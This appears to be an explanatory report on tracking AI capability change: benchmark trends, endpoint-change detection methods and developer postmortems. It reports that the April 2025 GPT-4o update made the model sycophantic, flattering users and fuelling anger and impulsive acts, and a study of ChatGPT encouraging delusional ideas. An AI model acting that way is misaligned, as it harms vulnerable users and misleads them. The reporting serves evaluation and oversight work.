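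In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new set of tasks, including some that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

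Critics have questioned both the human times and the curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which could distort the slope,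 but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian object mainly to the scale of METR's curve. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data, difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a straight line on METR's graph doesn't mean that each step was equally hard.

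People most often misread the METR graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply this. METR rejects the idea that an 8-hour horizon would mean this. Its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project, and its tasks come mainly from software and can be scored automatically. When METR had people judge the work as a whole, models did substantially worse.

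### Measures closer to paid work

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on real freelance jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

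The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which human evaluators judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The agent has to complete each project from start to finish.

Import AI (2026) reported that the best success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Months before the July figure, METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take people about 12 hours, roughly the length of the median freelance project. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance in 3D design or video work, where a client also has to like the result.

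In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 41.3 percent of projects by Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort were acceptable, compared with about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A 20-point gap on 240 projects is far larger than chance would explain. The same two models are 5 points apart on the ECI, which represents four months' worth of progress, yet one produced almost twice as many acceptable projects as the other. A chart that uses only one of these measures can make the same change look modest or dramatic.

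Even a high automation rate wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that each task is well defined and fairly self-contained. Their colleague Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

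OpenAI has measured its own agents on the tasks its researchers actually give them. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, sorts the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
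|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures come from real work, but the set of tasks isn't fixed. Researchers choose what to hand over, and their choices change as they learn what agents do well. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79 percent on monitoring tasks and 25 percent on coding tasks. If researchers assign equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 52 percent. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the total, the overall rate rises to about 66 percent even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Commenting on OpenAI's previous report, in September,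 The Rundown AI noted that the charts of success rates left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

METR has measured how people perform with different models on the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment should keep differences in skill between the two groups small on average. This was a pilot with a single task, so the figure is weak evidence about other work, but a company could use the same method to test whether a new version helps its own staff.

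### One number or a profile

A single score is easiest to defend when abilities rise together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers across more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas.

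Even when models improve broadly, they still differ in ways that matter when choosing one. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on an index built only from software engineering benchmarks. Astra scored 170 in mathematics. A programming team that switched to Astra because of its overall lead might have ended up with a weaker tool.

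Item response models can accommodate such differences by giving each test-taker several abilities. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four, partly because some benchmarks are very easy for people and hard for AI, which makes no sense if difficulty is a single number. ADeLe, a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2025, rates how much each test item demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Someone considering a new use for the model can rate the job on the same scales and see whether any demand exceeds the model's ability.

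A profile gives more detail than a single score, but each of its estimates is less certain because the same amount of test data has to support many estimates instead of one. A single number from a large pool of tests is better for tracking the pace of progress over several years. A profile is more useful for deciding whether to use an assistant for a particular job, provided each part of it is based on enough test items.

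### A dated capability register

Neither an index nor a profile records when an assistant became able to do a specific thing, such as reconciling a company's accounts. For that, a developer or a business customer can keep a capability register, a dated list of tasks and results. An entry in such a register might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 November 2026 |
| Task | Match 60 supplier invoices to a bank statement and list every discrepancy |
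| Conditions | Scanned invoices in English, 30-minute limit, no human help |
| Result | 31 complete successes on 50 different sets (62 percent) |
| Version | Model snapshot, version of the harness, app or API |
| Elicitation | Fourth draft of the instructions, spreadsheet tool, high effort, one attempt per set |
| Grading | Answer key, second edition |

A success rate is more informative than a tick for "can do this". An assistant may succeed at a task once in 50 attempts, a full year before it can do the task reliably, and a customer needs to know which stage it has reached. The register should also include failures. Without them, a later success has no baseline, and the date someone first tried a task can be mistaken for the date the assistant learned it.

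Corrections also need dates. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its calculations, an extra penalty term that had kept its curves from fitting the data as closely as possible, and noted in its public log that this affected its measurements. Without that note, a reader comparing a horizon from February with one published in April might have mistaken part of the correction for progress. A tester that keeps its raw results, as METR does, can recalculate all the old values at once.

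### Separating better elicitation from growth

The elicitation field matters because better prompts and tools can be mistaken for a better model. OpenAI, for instance, attributes a gain in GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC-AGI series, to two API settings. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, "compaction", condenses earlier material so that a long task fits within the model's limits.

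Spending can also raise success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day. An ordinary subscriber may not be able to match a success rate achieved on that budget, and a rate that rises along with spending is not purely a sign of better models.

To separate the two causes, the tester runs the old model again with the new elicitation and, if possible, the new model with the old elicitation. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

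| | Old instructions and tools | New instructions and tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40% | 52% |
| **New model** | 55% | 70% |

Only part of the 30-point gain between the first and last results came from the new model, though a tester who had only those two results would credit it with all 30. Better instructions and tools alone raise the old model's score by 12 points, which leaves 18 for the change of model. If the model is changed first, it adds 15 points, and the better instructions and tools add the other 15. The estimates differ because the new model benefits more from the better instructions and tools, so the model's contribution should be reported as a range of 15 to 18 points.

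The right figure to chart depends on the chart's purpose. Users of the finished assistant benefit from the full 30 points if the developer builds the new instructions and tools into the product. Someone who wants to know how fast models are improving needs the smaller figure. The 52 percent result also belongs in the register as a new entry for the old model, with a note that the model already had the ability.

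Testing every model with the same set-up is not always fair, because instructions written for one model may suit its successor badly. METR adjusts its harness to each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the main test on separate ones. This gives each model a reasonable chance to show what it can do, but the result then depends partly on the skill and effort of the people adjusting the harness. Running the new model with both the old set-up and one adapted to it shows how much the adaptation changes the result.

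All of this requires access to the old model. Stored answers can't replace it because they don't show how it would have responded to better instructions, so testers should do the extra runs while both versions are available. They can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and test it each time they change their methods. If its score rises, the new methods must be responsible for at least some of the apparent progress, although other models may benefit more or less from them.

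## What can outsiders detect when a change is not announced?

A tester who has both versions of an assistant can compare them directly. Someone who can reach the assistant only through the provider's servers may not know that a second version exists. That person can only send prompts and look for changes in the answers, where the provider's terms allow such testing.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

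In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4, then the most capable model behind ChatGPT, was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published measurements that seemed to prove the users right. They had sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The final version of their paper gives these results for GPT-4:

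| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range (500 ranges) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Solve an easy programming problem (50 problems) | Runs as delivered and passes the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing questions (340) | Correct | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exactly right | 24.6% | 27.2% |
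| Questions that need several searches (7,405) | Exactly right | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The study measured how much two known versions of "GPT-4" differed. OpenAI offered both by name as dated snapshots, so the study did not uncover a silent update.

The differences were too large to be due to chance. When the researchers gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice, 2.8 percent of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Between the two versions, 27 percent differed. Kaplan considers this repeat test the closest that earlier studies of deployed models came to checking a measurement against an unchanged model, but points out that none of those studies stated how small a change it could have detected.

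### Had GPT-4 lost an ability?

The first version of the paper, which spread widely online, reported that GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. The later version reported a fall from 84 percent to 51 percent.

Both pairs of figures are correct, but they describe different sets of questions. The first version asked about 500 numbers that were all prime, so the right answer was always yes. The later version added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. Splitting its results by type of number reproduces the original figures:

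| Numbers tested | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version classified almost every number as composite, so its score would be very low on a list of primes, nearly perfect on a list of composites, and about 50 percent on an equal mixture.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, had noticed the problem with the study's first version. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. In their view, neither version could test whether a number was prime, and only the habitual guess had changed. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from its long initial training, which developers don't repeat, while the cheaper training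 that follows mainly affects how it behaves. The study therefore showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

The March version's 70.4 percent on composites seems to contradict this, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored zero. The two tests used different numbers, which can explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67 percent of composites are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that looked only at the last digit and called everything else prime would therefore have scored about 67 percent. One of the March version's answers wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, which fits this explanation. The June version had probably stopped applying a shortcut, rather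 than lost a general method.

Happy numbers provide a better test, because a model can't do well by favouring yes or no. A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many such numbers a short range contained, with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
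| Think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

When both versions of GPT-4 answered immediately, the June version did slightly better. It fell behind only when the prompt asked for step-by-step work, which it usually didn't provide. Its answers to that prompt averaged 10 characters, compared with more than 2,000 in March. This strongly suggests a change in behaviour. But showing that the ability had survived would have required a prompt that made the June version write out its working and match the March score. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that slightly different prompts were enough to bring out GPT-4's capabilities.

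Their objection is strongest for the programming problems. The June version usually put formatting marks around its code, though the prompt asked for code alone, and the marks stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the March version still solved 52 percent of the problems, while the June version solved 70 percent. With only 50 problems, this rise is not quite statistically significant if one treats the two results as separate samples, but it gives no sign of a decline.

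Formatting had a similar effect in a test of whether GPT-4 could answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5 to 0.5 percent. The June version used the brackets but capitalized "Yes".

This criticism does not undermine the study's evidence that behaviour had changed. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen most of its working programs fail in June, even if the code itself had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability, because instructions that took a long time to work out may stop working.

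### Comparing samples of answers

To detect an unannounced change, someone has to repeatedly test the same endpoint, the address at which a provider offers a particular model. A company can't detect such a change by comparing two named versions.

A few spot checks are not enough to detect an unannounced change. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause, but one pass and one failure could easily be chance. Running a full benchmark several times a day gives better evidence but is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the testing cost $5 a day.

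Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the text of the answers without grading them. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs that the model has to continue.
2. Collect about 10 answers to each prompt as a reference, either from the same endpoint at an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model.
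3. Collect the same number of answers from the endpoint now.
4. Measure how similar the answers to each prompt are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character.
5. Calculate the distance between the two samples:

distance = similarity within the old sample + similarity within the new sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

Suppose two answers from the same sample typically match at 20 positions. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer and a new one should also match at about 20, so the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If an old answer and a new one match at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12.

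To find out whether chance could produce such a distance, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again. The tester does this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that gave a distance at least as large as the original one.

In simulations with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the method's typical detection rate for quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated) was 77 percent. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves. Answers from 11 of the 31 differed measurably from the originals' answers. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo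 did. Each test cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up when tests are repeated every hour.

### Tracking the probability of one token

An answer shows only the tokens that the model chose. Before choosing each one, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that outsiders can use these numbers to detect a change, with requests that contain only the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.

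The prompt is unrelated to the change they are looking for. It still works because further training or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the output probabilities for almost any prompt.

The probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, partly because the provider's computers process each request together with other people's. The method therefore collects several replies from each period and averages the log probability of each token. The test statistic is the average size of the differences:

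S = average of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

If the averages for three tokens move by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03, then S is 0.06. Shuffling the replies, as in Model Equality Testing, shows how often chance would produce a value that large.

To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The changes ranged from drastic to tiny, such as a single step of further training on one conversation. Tracking probabilities could detect even a single step of ordinary training, although a lighter kind of training that adjusts far fewer numbers was hard for every method to detect. Tracking probabilities could also detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing became reliable only when half of them were removed.

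Outsiders often cannot get the log probabilities this method needs. When the researchers tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, only 23 percent returned them. Providers can also make such monitoring more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

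### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity using only the model's answers. At a temperature of zero, a small change to the weights won't alter the answer if one token is far more probable than the rest. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding errors decide between them, and even a slight change to the model can give one a steady lead. The researchers proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit relative to the noise when the top tokens are tied, and vanishes when they are not.

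To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. Three attempts reveal a prompt with two equally likely answers 75 percent of the time, because the chance of getting the same answer all three times is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. For most endpoints, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline and later sends each prompt three more times. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because that happens a quarter of the time without one. If all five prompts gave three identical answers, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the probability of that result without a change is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

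In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers moved a long way from the baseline and stayed there for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. Only one of the eight changes had direct confirmation, in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model.

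This method doesn't need log probabilities, but it does require access to the first token the model produces, so it failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78 percent of 131 endpoints, more than three times the share that returned log probabilities in the earlier study.

### Accuracy and cost

The standard measure of accuracy here is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. A method that guessed would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The costs below are for checking one endpoint every hour for a year, at the prices of GPT-4.1:

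| Method | What the endpoint must return | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied prompts | First token, at low temperature | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The uncertainty ranges for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so it is unclear which is more accurate. The last row comes from a later test with different models and different changes. In that test, Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 at $67 a year after the researchers adjusted its settings, so its score of 0.67 understates what it can do.

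All these figures also depend on the size of the changes. A completely different model is easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The researchers wanted to catch resellers that charge for one model and supply a cheaper one. They prompted the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. In tests of four models, 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost less than five cents.

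### Four months of hourly checks

Log probability tracking is so cheap that Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues could check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million replies.

The study had no record of when the providers had changed something, so it set a strict standard. For each endpoint, it compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next. It flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This should keep false alarms rare, but it probably also made the study miss many small changes.

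The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The tracking times for each endpoint add up to 43 years, so an endpoint had a little less than one suspected change a year on average. The rate varied greatly between providers. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 years of combined tracking, while OpenAI had none in 6.9.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts an open model can compress it or run it on different hardware and software, even though the published weights stay the same. The count is high partly because about four fifths of the endpoints the researchers chose seem to have served open-weight models. Even so, those endpoints changed roughly once a year, compared with about once every four years for the closed models of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The rate for closed models is very uncertain because it is based on only three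 changes.

The researchers asked some providers about changes they had noticed early in the study. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the 37 changes remain suspected.

### What an alarm leaves open

Outsiders can detect that a model's behavior has changed without being able to tell why. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service that regularly sends each endpoint 800 short requests. In December 2025 the service flagged a change at a provider called Parasail, which explained that a machine had failed and it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. From outside, this looked much like a new model. Miao and colleagues likewise found that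 different settings could trigger an alarm even though the model was the same.

An alarm also does not show whether the assistant has become better or worse, because all these methods measure only how much its outputs have changed. For example, GPT-4's programming answers in June 2023 would have set off an alarm whether one cared about the added formatting or the correctness of the code itself.

The distance between two endpoints' answers is only a rough guide to how much their performance differs. When Gao and colleagues compared the Llama endpoints on a programming benchmark, distance accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems, because one produced faulty code and the other produced nonsense.

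Greater sensitivity makes it harder to tell which alarms matter. Few users would care about one step of further training on a single conversation. In one of the 37 changes in the field study, the probabilities stayed the same, so the provider had probably made only a superficial adjustment to how it turned tokens into text. Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of one provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm in November 2025, while the endpoint run by the model's own developer triggered none. A customer who gets an alarm at every check can conclude that the service is inconsistent, but can't use the alarms to decide when to test it again.

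Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues therefore recommend using their detector to decide when to run more thorough tests. A firm that uses a model to read invoices could check the endpoint every hour for a few cents a year. It would rerun its own invoice tests only after an alarm, to see whether the change affected its work.

Outside tests can also miss changes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test does not certify a faithful service, because the result covers only the answers examined. A provider could also recognise a monitoring prompt such as "x" and keep its response to that prompt steady while changing everything else. Even without deception, a method that checks only one token can miss a change that affects only the length of answers or the later stages of a conversation.

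In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations between ChatGPT and another AI model that simulated a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Two research assistants graded how often ChatGPT encouraged those ideas or pushed back. When the researchers repeated the test two months later through the same API alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A one-token test might have revealed a change behind the alias, but not how that change could affect vulnerable users.

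The same study found that tests through the API may not reflect what people encounter in the app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, though the difference was smaller. Each result rests on only 14 conversations. Still, because the gap changed direction between the models, an outsider can't estimate how the app behaves by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

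## Why do developers' own tests miss changes that users notice?

Unlike outsiders, developers know what they have changed and can test an update before anyone else uses it. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both released updates that passed their tests and soon drew complaints from users. Both companies later published accounts of what went wrong.

### Checks before and during a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of ChatGPT's models at the time. It ran fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Expert staff talked to the new model to see whether its answers felt right. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares its results with the old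 version's. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product.

Developers can also release a new version gradually. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends starting with shadow traffic, which means copying live requests to the new version and recording its answers without showing them to users. A canary release follows, in which the new version answers a small share of real requests. For changes to an assistant's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests a share of 5 to 10 percent for 24 to 48 hours. The team monitors delays, errors and user dissatisfaction, and restores the old version if these get worse.

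Canary releases come from ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that software developers judge a new version by how much people use it and how well the system runs, and that there is little research on how well canary releases carry over to AI models. Crashes will hurt a program's results on these measures, but an assistant that has started to flatter people may do better on them than before.

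### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The sycophancy came from the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

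Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but two points lower on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If the main signal's share falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against the good test results, and it decided to release the model.

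OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded. A model trained to please users will probably do well on a test of whether users are pleased, so the good result was weak evidence that its answers had become better for them.

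OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behavioural problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates. Giving testers more weight would have prevented this release, but one failure doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

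In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to a paused session |
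| Limit on the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | Less wordy answers |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks. At the old default, "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" gave slightly worse results with much less waiting on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good trade, so it made "medium" the default and explained the change in the product. Many users disagreed, and most users stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic had seen the loss of quality in its tests but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

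The second change contained a bug. During a long task, the harness normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the bug deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see its earlier edits but not the reasons for them, and it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

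Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of automated test all missed the fault. It appeared only after a long pause, and tests that run straight through don't include one. Anthropic's staff also use Claude Code, but two unrelated changes made the fault hard to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other, a change to how the program displays reasoning, hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code with the related code available, Opus 4.7 found the mistake but Opus 4.6 did not.

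Anthropic made the third change because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. A new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests while removing lines from the prompt, and one test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the drop was 3 percentage points, detecting it reliably could take about 870 shared tasks, as in the earlier example.

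The three changes affected different people at different times, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. In early April, someone who used the default effort and often left sessions open could have had two of the problems at once, while someone who chose high effort and never took a long break would have had neither. The complaints should all have stopped from 11 April until the length limit was introduced on the 16th.

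Anthropic began to investigate in early March, when only the lower effort setting was in place. At first, it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its own tests nor its staff's experience reproduced what users described. It has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

### Faults in the servers in 2025

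Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a different cause: faults in the computers and software that ran Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 25 and 26 August, two more faults began affecting how some models selected words. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes excluded the most probable next token, but could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

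The first fault initially affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, so a test of 500 requests would have included about four affected ones. Even if all four had failed, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points. That is less than half the test's standard error, which is 1.8 points for an assistant that scores 80 percent. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the fault harder to detect from test scores.

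Some users were much more likely to notice the fault because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. A fault that was rare overall could therefore spoil a whole session. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

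Anthropic used canary releases, but it did not immediately connect the complaints to the routine change of 29 August. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Tests before a release cannot find a fault that arises afterwards, so Anthropic said it would test quality continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

### Why more of the same tests would not have been enough

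Tests detect changes only in the behavior they measure, so a developer could double the number of mathematics questions in its test set and learn nothing new about sycophancy. OpenAI's tests missed an odder change for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to count how often it appeared. No test score had fallen, because an occasional metaphor about goblins doesn't make an answer wrong.

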